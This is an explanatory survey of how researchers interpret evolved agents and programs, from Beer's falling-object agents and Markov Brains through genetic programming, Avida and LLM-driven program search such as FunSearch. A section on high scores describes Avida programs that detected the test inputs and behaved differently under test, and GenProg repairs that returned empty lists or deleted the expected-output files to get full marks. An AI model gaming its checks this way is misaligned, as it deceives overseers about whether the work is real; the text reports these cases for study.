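He argued that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises from the network, the body and the falling object together, not from the network alone. His tests with stationary objects support this. When he held an object very close to the agent, the agent centred diamonds and avoided circles, the reverse of its normal behaviour. In a normal trial, the agent would have caught or avoided the object before it came that close.

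Beer had described circle-detecting agents in a 1996 paper without analysing them. Paul Fitzpatrick evolved agents to the same general design for *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a course paper at MIT. Beer had speculated that the agents might tell "smooth" objects from "pointy" ones. Fitzpatrick's agents all used width instead, which he called a "hack" that the choice of object sizes had made possible. When he gave circles and diamonds the same width, the best agent he could evolve worked, but not robustly.

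To find the relevant sensors, Fitzpatrick fed one sensor the signals it would have received from the opposite shape and left the others alone. This would be almost impossible with an animal. Blinding the sensor instead would have affected everything the agent did, including its ability to approach the object. Only two of the seven sensors significantly affected the agent's choice. With a circle, there was a gap between the periods when these two sensors were active, while with a diamond the periods overlapped. Fitzpatrick could make the agent approach or retreat by artificially changing the length of this gap.

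He then gave each interneuron a brief "kick" at different moments. Kicks to three of the five had little effect at any time, but a kick to either of the other two could reverse the agent's response if it came within a short window. For objects on the other side, the mirror-image neurons mattered instead. Every interneuron's activity correlated with the object's width, so correlation alone could not have identified the important ones.

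Fitzpatrick concluded that the agent had no representation of shape in the conventional sense, and that the sensitive window was better described as a bifurcation, a point at which a small difference sends the system down one of two paths. But he mentioned in a footnote that another of his agents had a neuron that went high for diamonds and low for circles. He added that even this neuron would count as a representation for the agent only if something inside the agent used it as one. Still, the footnote suggests that a shape detector can evolve for this task, even though Beer's agent didn't have one.

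The two analysed agents also differ from each other. Fitzpatrick's responds to a change of shape only during a limited early period, while Beer's remains sensitive until late in the fall. Although they share a wiring plan and rely on the same cue, an explanation of one would be wrong about the other. This is another example of degeneracy. Beer acknowledged that he had not yet studied how far his results apply to other agents evolved for the task. He and his colleagues had studied this question for evolved walking circuits by comparing many successful ones.

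### One agent, two explanations

A falling circle stays in view throughout, so Beer's agent needs little memory. He later worked with Paul Williams on a task that requires more, which he describes in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*. The agent encounters two objects in turn and must catch the second if it is smaller than the first, and avoid it otherwise. The size of the first object must therefore leave some trace that lasts until the second arrives.

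Beer and Williams explained the agent twice, once with information theory and once with dynamics. Information theory measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the first object has one of four equally likely sizes. The state of the neurons carries two bits about the size if each size leaves them in a different state, and none if all four leave them in the same state. Beer and Williams used such measures to follow information about the objects' sizes through the neurons until it combined into a decision.

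The dynamical explanation follows the neurons' states. Beer and Williams froze the sensory input at successive moments and worked out where the network would settle, as with the map for the circle-catching agent. Early in the second object's fall, the network is heading for the same steady state in every trial. Later the changing input creates two steady states, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the trials divide between them.

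The two accounts fit together because they describe the same trials. The network's state carries information about the first object's size as long as different sizes send it along separate paths, and loses that information when the paths merge. Information theory measures how much of this information the network retains, while dynamics explains what keeps the paths apart and how they lead to an action. Beer therefore treats the theories as two "mathematical lenses" rather than as rivals.

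Some of the evolved agents relied almost entirely on their networks to make the comparison, while others also relied heavily on their bodies. Recording only the neurons in the second group would leave out part of the mechanism.

### Markov Brains and a measure of representation

A Markov Brain is an evolved network whose neurons are either on or off. Logic gates read the states of some neurons and set the states of others at each time step, and the genotype specifies the gates and their connections. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami used these networks to ask whether evolution produces internal representations, and proposed a way to measure them (*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, 2012).

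They defined a representation as information about the world that a network holds in its internal states and that its sensors do not currently provide. This rules out devices like a camera, whose internal state only copies its input. The measure is:

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

E is the state of the environment, S is the state of the sensors, and M is the state of the rest of the network. H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the environment, in bits, given the sensor readings, and H(E | S, M) is the uncertainty given the internal states as well. R is therefore the information about the environment that the internal states add to the sensor readings.

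Suppose a block is moving left or right with equal probability, and the current sensor readings fit both directions, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. An internal neuron that has stored the direction from earlier readings removes that uncertainty, so R is 1. If the neuron only copies a sensor, R is 0.

The task was a variation on Beer's. Blocks two or four cells wide fell diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent's four sensors had a two-cell gap in the middle, so many readings could come from either kind of block. The agent had to combine readings from at least two moments to succeed. Each network had 16 nodes: four sensors, two motors and ten internal nodes.

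Marstaller and colleagues ran the search 200 times with Markov Brains and 200 times with more conventional neural networks whose wiring could also evolve. After 10,000 generations, 18 of the Markov Brain runs had produced perfect agents. None of the conventional networks was perfect, though the best got 77 of the 80 test cases right. R rose during evolution in both groups. At the end of the runs, Markov Brains with higher R tended to have higher fitness (a rank correlation of 0.55). The conventional networks showed no significant correlation, so a high R is not a general requirement for doing well.

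R was higher when Marstaller and colleagues compared the internal states with the environment one step earlier, and higher still with the environment two steps earlier. This fits a task in which the agent needs at least two readings to work out which way the block is moving. They also measured R separately for each node and for each of four features, such as the block's size and direction. Some nodes mostly held information about one feature and others about several, and most features were spread over more than one node.

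These findings conflict less with Beer's than they seem to. Beer objected to using the word "representation" for any internal state that correlates with the world, because the word would then explain very little. R excludes whatever the sensors currently show, but it still measures correlation. All the interneurons in Fitzpatrick's agent correlated with width, so R might well be above zero for that agent too, even though he found no representation in it. R also depends on which features the experimenter chooses, and it will miss information about any others.

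A Markov Brain made of fixed logic gates can be written out completely, which no one can do for Thompson's chip. Marstaller and colleagues did this for one perfect agent. After they removed the nodes that did nothing, eight rules made of AND, OR and NOT described the whole network. Anyone could use these rules to predict the agent's every move. But one rule combines the states of seven nodes, several nodes feed back into themselves, and the motor nodes also serve as memory. The researchers called such designs "epistemically opaque", meaning that people do not understand them at a fundamental level even with the full rules. A shorter set of rules may exist, but computer scientists believe that finding the shortest is intractable in general.

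### Testing a neuroscientist's tool on known circuits

Because the wiring of a Markov Brain is known, it can serve as a test for methods that neuroscientists use on real brains. One of these is transfer entropy, a common measure of the flow of information from one neuron to another. It is the amount by which the past of neuron X improves a prediction of neuron Y, beyond what Y's own past provides:

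TE(X→Y) = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y, past X)

Transfer entropy considers one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of neurons that act jointly. Suppose neuron Z switches on when exactly one of neurons X and Y is on, a rule called XOR. X and Y together determine Z, but if each is independently on half the time, knowing only one of them leaves Z as uncertain as before. The transfer entropy from each neuron to Z is therefore zero, even though both influence Z.

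The error is smaller for an AND gate. The output has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits, so the two together account for 0.62 bits and leave out 0.19.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested how well transfer entropy infers information flow in evolved circuits. They evolved 100 populations of Markov Brains to detect the direction of a moving stimulus from two sensors, and another 100 to identify which of five directions a sound came from. They then took each circuit that performed its task perfectly and removed its gates one at a time to find which were essential. The perfect motion detectors had from 4 to 17 gates.

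Using only the essential gates, they calculated that transfer entropy could correctly account for at most 3.31 bits of information flow in an average motion detector and would misjudge at least 1.33 bits. For sound localisation, the corresponding limits were 3.95 and 2.39 bits.

They also recorded every neuron while the circuits did their tasks, calculated the transfer entropy between every pair, and counted any value above zero as a link. They compared these links with the real influences, which they had worked out from the circuits' wiring and logic.

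| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits from 100 populations | 98 | 71 |
| Average number of essential gates | 5.23 | 7.13 |
| Share of real links detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of absent links wrongly reported | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Real links detected per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links reported per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

The false-alarm rates look low because most pairs of neurons have no link. But on these averages, about 54% of the links reported in motion detectors and about 62% of those in sound localisers did not exist. Some reported links ran opposite to the actual direction of influence. A stricter threshold would remove some false links but miss more real ones.

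The conditions were also unusually favourable. The neurons were free of noise, the researchers recorded all of them under every possible input, and they knew that each state depended only on the one before. Recordings from an animal have none of these advantages. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami point out that their map of real influences was an approximation, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the errors. A diagram of a real brain's information flow deserves considerable caution if it rests on transfer entropy alone.

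### The cost of additional neurons

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami worked out the true influences in their circuits from a table with a row for every possible state of the network. With 16 neurons, the table has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, rows. Each extra neuron doubles it, so 30 neurons would require more than a billion rows and 50 more than a quadrillion. Transfer entropy between pairs takes much less computation, since 50 neurons form only 2,450 ordered pairs. But pairwise measurements miss joint effects like XOR, and the computation needed to measure groups of neurons may grow exponentially. R has a similar problem, because finding the combination of nodes that best represents a feature would require searching all the ways of dividing up the network, and even ten nodes can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways.

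In dynamical analysis, the analyst has to find a revealing view of the system but does not need a complete list of its states. Beer's system has 16 variables (14 neurons and two coordinates), so there are 560 ways to choose three of them to view. With 50 neurons, there would be 22,100. Beer's agent was also simpler than its 14 neurons suggest. He set one interneuron aside and the other four formed mirror-image pairs, so he had only two kinds of interneuron to explain. Fitzpatrick considered a CTRNN with more than two neurons hard to analyse directly, and therefore started with experiments on behaviour.

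Beer was more hopeful. He noted that an agent visits only a tiny fraction of its possible states during normal behaviour, so an analyst can concentrate on the few variables that matter in those states. If that remains true in larger networks, the difficulty of analysis will depend more on the number of important variables than on the number of neurons. His analysis of one small agent supports this, but he expected researchers to need new mathematical tools for reducing the number of variables.

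Some later work has used smaller networks and studied more of them. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, a manuscript from 2022 or later, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo evolved pairs of agents that had to find each other on a ring while ignoring a fixed object and a "shadow" that moved with the partner. Each agent had a CTRNN of two, three or four neurons. Of 300 runs, 34 produced agents that passed the original test, and 26 of these also passed a much stricter one with 36,000 starting conditions. Some successful pairs crossed each other's path a few times and then stayed close, while others kept crossing indefinitely.

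Even such tiny networks relied on things their designers had not intended. In preliminary tests, Merritt and colleagues found that many successful agents used the fixed object or the shadow to find their partners. The simulation advances time in small steps, and most agents that evolved with larger steps failed when the researchers made the steps smaller. Those agents had adapted to an artefact of the simulation, much as Thompson's circuit had adapted to its chip. Merritt and colleagues then used smaller steps during evolution, and removed the fixed object in some trials and the shadow in others.

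None of the networks in these studies had more than 16 neurons, so the studies don't show whether anyone could explain a network of several dozen neurons in as much detail. Research on larger systems often starts with additional information, such as the known wiring of a worm's nervous system, or with different tools, such as the interpretability methods developed for large trained networks.

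## Programs evolved by random mutation

Genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs. A programmer can learn more from reading an evolved program line by line than from reading a list of evolved connection weights, but the program can still be hard to understand. Most of its instructions may do nothing, and the rest may score well for a reason the experimenter never considered. In the experiments below, every change to a program is random, whereas in some newer systems a language model writes the changes.

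### Programs as trees

Koza's method represents a program as a tree. In the formula (x × x) + 1, the plus sign is the root, and its two branches are x × x and 1. Each operation, input or number is a node, so this tree has five nodes. To score a program, the computer runs it on a set of test cases and compares its outputs with the right answers. Crossover swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Because branches differ in size, a child can be larger or smaller than either parent.

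Suppose the search has to find a formula for x² + x, and the score is the total error on four test cases, so lower is better. Two of the candidates are:

- A: (x × x) + 1
- B: 2 × (x + (x − x) × (x + 3))

Crossover happens to swap the 1 in A with everything inside B's outer brackets. One child is (x × x) + (x + (x − x) × (x + 3)), and the other is 2 × 1.

| x | Right answer | A | B | First child | Second child |
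|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Total error | | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The first child is perfect, but we can simplify it by hand from 13 nodes to five. Since x − x is always 0, the product (x − x) × (x + 3) is also 0, and adding it to x leaves x. The program therefore reduces to (x × x) + x. The branch x + 3 has no effect on the output, and neither would anything that replaced it. Genetic programmers call such a branch an intron, a term borrowed from genetics.

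### Why programs grow without getting better

Evolved programs tend to keep growing long after they have stopped improving, which researchers call bloat. William Langdon, in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000), measured how fast programs grow. One of his tasks was to find a formula for x⁴ − x² from ten test cases. The programs could use x, random constants, and the four arithmetic operations. Each population had 50 programs, and new ones came from crossover or copying, without mutation. A program tree of 11 nodes is enough for this task, but Langdon allowed trees of up to a million nodes.

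In nine of ten runs the programs bloated, and three of these hit the million-node limit before generation 600. The tenth run got stuck on a program with three nodes. In most generations the best score did not improve. Tree depth, the number of levels from the root to the farthest node, grew by an average of about 2.4 per generation.

Langdon had predicted that program size would eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. A typical random tree with n operations has a depth of about 2√(πn), so n is roughly the depth squared divided by 4π. If depth grows steadily, size should grow quadratically. Between generations 12 and 400, average size grew roughly as the number of generations to the power 1.9, so doubling the number of generations multiplied the size by about 3.7.

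One explanation of bloat is that useless code protects a program from harmful crossover. In the 13-node formula above, a swap at any of the three nodes of x + 3 leaves the output unchanged. If that branch grew to 91 nodes, 91 of the formula's 101 nodes would be safe places for a swap. Once improvements become rare, programs do best when their children work as well as they do, and programs full of useless code have more such children. Also, a swap inside x + 3 can remove at most three nodes, but it can insert a branch of any size.

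The other main explanation for bloat is that there are more large solutions than small ones. The number of possible programs rises roughly exponentially with length, and above a certain size the proportion that reaches a given score hardly changes. Only a few five-node trees compute x² + x, but endless larger ones do, because a branch multiplied by zero can be added without changing the result. When a search can no longer find better programs, it drifts among equally good ones, and most of those are large. Langdon, Soule and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, attributed bloat mainly to this effect. The two explanations are compatible, but the protection account does not predict how fast programs will grow. It had led some researchers to expect exponential growth, which Langdon did not find.

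A much longer experiment supports a role for protection. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved programs for the 6-multiplexer task, in which two of six input bits determine which of the other four the program should output. With only 64 possible inputs, the computer could test them all. In one typical run, a perfect program at generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. Another at generation 500 had 16,831 instructions, of which 141 affected the output. The working parts of the two programs were similar.

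The working code sat near the root. Around it were branches that always gave the same output, such as (x − x) × (x + 3), and beneath those were thousands of useless instructions. Crossover rarely hit the working code, but when it did, selection removed the damaged children. These tended to be smaller than average, so removing them kept the average program size rising.

Langdon suggested that this process limits itself. Once the trees are so large that crossover damages fewer than one child per generation, every program has the same score and selection has no effect. Tree size should then rise and fall at random. He estimated that this would begin when the size of a tree was about the population size multiplied by the size of the working code. To test the idea, he ran populations of 50 for 100,000 generations with no size limit. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115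 million nodes, but by the end the average tree had shrunk to between 0.01% and 6% of the run's maximum. This fits his account, though his estimate of the limit was rough and he did not know the size of the working code in those runs.

### A complete lineage in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) explains how a program acquired its useful instructions, using a complete record of its ancestry. The program evolved in Avida, a software platform in which programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processing time. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Avida has no crossover.

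Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions handled copying, and the other 35 were filler. A copying error could insert an instruction, delete one, or replace one with any of the 26 in Avida's language. The original program averaged 0.225 mutations per copy.

Programs earned extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings have the same bit and 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction in the language was NAND, which outputs 0 if both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NAND operations. Here is one way to do it with four-bit strings:

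| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | | P = 1100, Q = 1010 |
| 1 | P NAND Q | 0111 |
| 2 | P NAND step 1 | 1011 |
| 3 | Q NAND step 1 | 1101 |
| 4 | step 2 NAND step 3 | 0110 |
| 5 | step 4 NAND step 4 | 1001 |

A program also needs instructions to read the inputs, move intermediate results around and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing speed by 32, while performing the simplest functions multiplied it by 2.

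EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues studied one of these populations in detail, tracing the most common program at the end of the run back to the original. Its lineage contained 344 steps at which a program differed from its parent, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference to fitness, and 18 were harmful.

Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3%, so they could have spread by hitchhiking with helpful mutations that arose soon afterwards. But the mutation at step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform the NAND function, which cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, and the next mutation in the lineage produced the EQU function.

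The record alone could not show whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or was merely present when it appeared, so Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation from step 110 in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was necessary in that program. In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful. When the researchers reversed these mutations, three of the five programs lost EQU.

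They also ran a lesion test on the first program to perform EQU in the population they had traced. They replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing, and checked which functions survived. EQU depended on 35 instructions, of which 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and three were necessary for copying. All but one of the required instructions that had evolved since the original program were already in place before EQU appeared, which is why the final mutation could produce it.

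The same test on the first EQU program from each of the 23 populations found between 17 and 43 necessary instructions, with a median of 28. The 17 was suspicious because the handwritten program had 19. That evolved program turned out to be partly redundant. It could lose certain instructions one at a time without losing EQU, so counts from single lesions are minimum estimates. Thompson had the same problem with some cells of his evolved chip, which seemed unnecessary until he clamped them together.

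Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the simpler functions by running 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they produced more different genotypes on average than the original 50. In another experiment, they left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded at a time, covering all 36 combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. The simpler functions were evidently important intermediate steps, but no particular one was essential.

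The lineage and these experiments show how EQU arose, but not how the finished program works. Explaining that would require following the bits through the program and working out what each instruction does to them. Avida's programs are short and its rules are exact, so a person could do this by hand, but a different EQU program would need a new analysis. Nobody could have used one lineage to predict another, either. The populations that reached EQU took between 51 and 721 steps, and 27 populations never reached it.

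### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers on the EQU study, also used Avida to investigate how programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to study resistance to harmful mutations separately from gains in copying speed. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, he had the system test each new mutant in isolation and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but then started to rise.

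Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use random inputs like those outside the test. Programs then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the main population and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

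The same collection describes several failures of GenProg, a system that uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. GenProg scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every candidate when the files were missing.

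A high score can also expose a fault in a simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs were applying enormous forces, which produced numbers too large for the computer to store. The numbers rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

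In these cases, the only sign of a problem in the scores was that they were too good or rose when they should not have. To find the cause, the researchers had to look at the programs or at the system that scored them. The explanation was then usually simple, and much easier to confirm than any theory about Thompson's chip.

Suspiciously good results are sometimes correct. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a multiplexer task and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues suspected a bug in the scoring, but the program gave the right answer in every possible case. When they read the code, they found that the program relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Part of the solution was therefore in the system, and someone who read only the rules would have misunderstood it.

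### Equations that people can read

One way to avoid bloat is to include size in the score:

score = error + λ × number of nodes

λ sets the penalty for each node, and a lower score is better. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.1, the 13-node formula scores 1.3 and the equivalent five-node formula scores 0.5, so selection favours the shorter one. But with λ = 2, the five-node formula scores 10, while the single node x, which has an error of 6, scores 8. Selection would then favour x, even though it is wrong in three of the four test cases.

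Many systems report a range of formulas instead of choosing a penalty in advance. In this range, called a Pareto front, no formula is both simpler and more accurate than another. A person can then decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

This approach is common in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, where many methods are forms of genetic programming. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compared 25 methods on 24 datasets, including Kepler's astronomical data and Hubble's measurements of galaxies, and found that no method was best on every dataset. Five of the methods return a Pareto front, a set of formulas in which none is both simpler and more accurate than another.

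Evolved formulas can be both short and accurate. In *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025), small evolved models predicted survival about as well as much less transparent ones on all but one of the datasets. Short formulas are easier to read, but the researchers did not try to interpret these, and said only that they "stand a chance of being interpretable".

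Researchers can also simplify a program after the search instead of penalising size during it. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, compared the outputs of every branch in an evolved tree on the training data and, when two branches gave the same outputs, replaced the larger with the smaller. In the 13-node formula, this method would replace x + (x − x) × (x + 3) with x in one step.

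Banzhaf and Bakurov tested the method on five real datasets, including house prices and the strength of concrete. The method made the average program two to three times smaller without changing its outputs on the training data, apart from rare rounding errors. The smaller program may still behave differently on new data. If the only training values of x were −1, 0 and 1, the method could replace x × x × x with x, which would be wrong for x = 2. Such coincidences are less likely with hundreds of varied examples.

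Merging branches whose outputs were merely similar made programs 10 to 20 times smaller, and the average program in the population became slightly more accurate. But the best programs got worse, and with the roughest simplification they hardly improved during evolution. In one example, rough simplification reduced an evolved formula to a single node, which was of little use. Removing most of the useless code therefore does almost no harm, but further simplification starts to remove parts that the best programs need.

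Node counts measure readability only indirectly. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) asked people about readability directly. They started with equations that predict loan defaults or fraud by multiplying features together, each raised to some power. They fitted these equations with gradient descent rather than evolution, but long equations are just as hard to read either way. One equation for loan defaults was fully visible, but its 42 features made it too long to explain to a customer or a regulator.

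The researchers simplified such equations in several ways. Pruning removes the features with the smallest powers. A directional rule also discards the size of the remaining powers and keeps only whether each feature raises or lowers the risk. A scorecard turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition worth a whole number of points. In their worked example, the risk depends on credit utilisation to the power 1.4, months of employment to the power −0.9 and age to the power −0.4. The scorecard gives five points for high utilisation, three for short employment and one for low age. An applicant who meets the first two conditions gets eight points, above the threshold of six, so the scorecard flags the applicant as risky.

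Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified versions easier to read, though the two groups preferred different formats. Across four financial datasets, pruning barely reduced accuracy. With further simplification, the rules could remain good at identifying risky cases while their rankings of those cases matched the original equation's less and less. A lender can use the simple rule to explain decisions made with it, but if the decisions come from the full equation, showing customers the simple rule may give them the wrong reasons.

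Even an accurate explanation of an equation may not reveal much about the world, because the equation itself may fit the data poorly. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) tested whether plain-language explanations could accurately describe formulas found by symbolic regression. For one artificial dataset, 90% of the attempts to explain the formulas succeeded, although some of the formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variation in the data.

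## Programs evolved with language models writing the changes

Since 2023, several research groups have run genetic algorithms in which a large language model writes the changes to each program, instead of random mutation and crossover. The evolved programs have meaningful variable names, a familiar layout and often comments, so a programmer can follow them line by line. Some have led people to new mathematics, but others are hard even for specialists to explain.

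### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system published in December 2023. The user writes a fitness function and a program that is complete except for one short function, which starts out trivial. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two programs from the population, favouring those with high scores and those that are short.
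2. It puts their evolved functions into a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and adds an empty heading for version 2.
3. The language model continues the pattern by writing version 2.
4. The computer runs the new program. It discards the program if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise scores it and adds it to the population.

FunSearch divides its population of programs into separate "islands". It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. The published results took about a million samples from the language model.

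*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) describes a more powerful successor. Its prompts also contain background material and the results of earlier tests. The model returns a list of edits, each containing a piece of the current code and its replacement.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
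| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Number of scores | One | One or more |

Open-source versions soon followed. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

A random mutation has no purpose, so a reader can study only its effect. A language model has learned from code that people wrote, and it tends to make changes that a programmer might make, such as adding a penalty or adjusting a constant. But selection still depends on the score, and a misleading variable name or comment doesn't lower the score because it doesn't affect how the code runs. Comments can still affect the search, since they go back into the prompt with the code and may influence the next edit. AlphaEvolve's users can optionally have a second model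 grade qualities such as simplicity.

### A symmetry that people found by reading the code

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with n coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points add up to a multiple of three in every coordinate. For example, 00, 01 and 02 can't all be in the same cap set, because their coordinates add up to 0 and 3. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

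Romera-Paredes and colleagues supplied a program that ranks all the points by priority and adds them in that order, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple. With two coordinates and the order 00, 01, 02, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 22, it accepts 00 and 01, rejects 02, accepts 10 and 11, and rejects the rest. The resulting four points are the maximum. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and the result depends heavily on the order. FunSearch evolved the function that sets the priorities and found a cap set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

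The evolved function repeatedly checks whether three pairs of coordinates in opposite positions match: the second and the last, the third and the second-last, and the fourth and the third-last. The researchers called these matches "reflections" and used them to rewrite the cap set by hand as four groups of 128 points. The first group contains every point that has no zeros and at least two reflections. We can check its size without running the program. There are 2⁸, or 256, points with no zeros. Each pair matches in half of them, independently of the others, so at least two pairs match in four of the eight equally common cases, which gives 128 points.

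Reading another program led to a better result. The capacity, C, measures how fast cap sets can grow, and it is at least the nth root of the size of any cap set with n coordinates. The 512-point set therefore gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. Mathematicians get higher bounds from "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch evolved a program that builds an admissible set with 12 coordinates, which raised the best lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

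This program compares each coordinate with the ones four and eight places earlier, wrapping around at the start, so it links the coordinates in four groups of three. The researchers suspected, and then confirmed, that rotating the three values within any group turns one member of the set into another. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this symmetry. With 12 coordinates, a single decision now settled up to 3⁴, or 81, members at once, and the smaller search space made larger sets feasible. A set with 24 coordinates and 237,984 members raised the lower bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

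The symmetry doesn't explain why the program subtracts 6.3 from the priority in some cases and 2.2 in another. The mathematicians learned about the set from the program without needing to explain these numbers, because they could check the set itself.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, as *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) summarises. In some cases it generalised solutions for a few sizes into a formula for every size. Such a formula is more useful than a single record because people can try to prove it.

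### A packing rule that experts had to test from outside

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. The evolved rules used fewer bins, and the researchers said the programs tended to be interpretable. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested this claim on two of the rules.

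The first rule is for bins of size 150 and items between 20 and 100. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only open bin has 75 units left. Best fit uses that bin and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can fill. The evolved rule opens a new bin and saves the old one for a better match. Its code lists 11 cases, but they reduce to two. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less, the rule picks the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise, it picks the first bin that would still have more than 21 units left. Ten lines in the middle of the code never affect the choice, because an empty bin always outranks the bins they describe.

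This explanation also indicates when the rule will fail. The rule leaves bins partly empty for later items that may fit well, so it needs many items. With fewer than 90 items, best fit does better on average.

The second rule is for bins of size 100 and a different distribution of items. It gives each bin the score

f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where s is the size of the item, b is the space left in the bin and c is the bin's capacity. The program makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. It then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, and picks the highest result. Here are its choices for an item of size 40, with the same three bins listed in two different orders:

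| Space left in each bin | Scores before subtraction | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 100 | −42.3, −7.7, −6.4 | −42.3, 34.6, 1.3 | The bin with 90 left |
| 90, 60, 100 | −7.7, −42.3, −6.4 | −7.7, −34.6, 35.9 | The empty bin |

The order of the list changes the decision, even though it has no physical meaning. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out from the code why such a rule should pack well, so they had to run it on 50,000 items and compare each decision with that of "worst fit", which uses the emptiest open bin. The evolved rule mostly agreed with worst fit, but opened a new bin whenever worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. That threshold does not appear in the code. The rule's actual behaviour still differs noticeably from this summary.

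They then wrote a rule with two thresholds, one for a tight enough fit and one for a large enough gap, and tuned it in minutes on a laptop. The new rule beat the first FunSearch rule by 0.71% and the second by 0.12% on the distributions for which those rules had evolved. These margins are small, but the new rule is much simpler, and a person can retune it for other items. The second FunSearch rule did extremely badly on one of the other distributions they tried.

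FunSearch still deserves some credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed the general strategy of packing tightly or leaving plenty of room. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that knowing that best fit could be beaten probably helped.

### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

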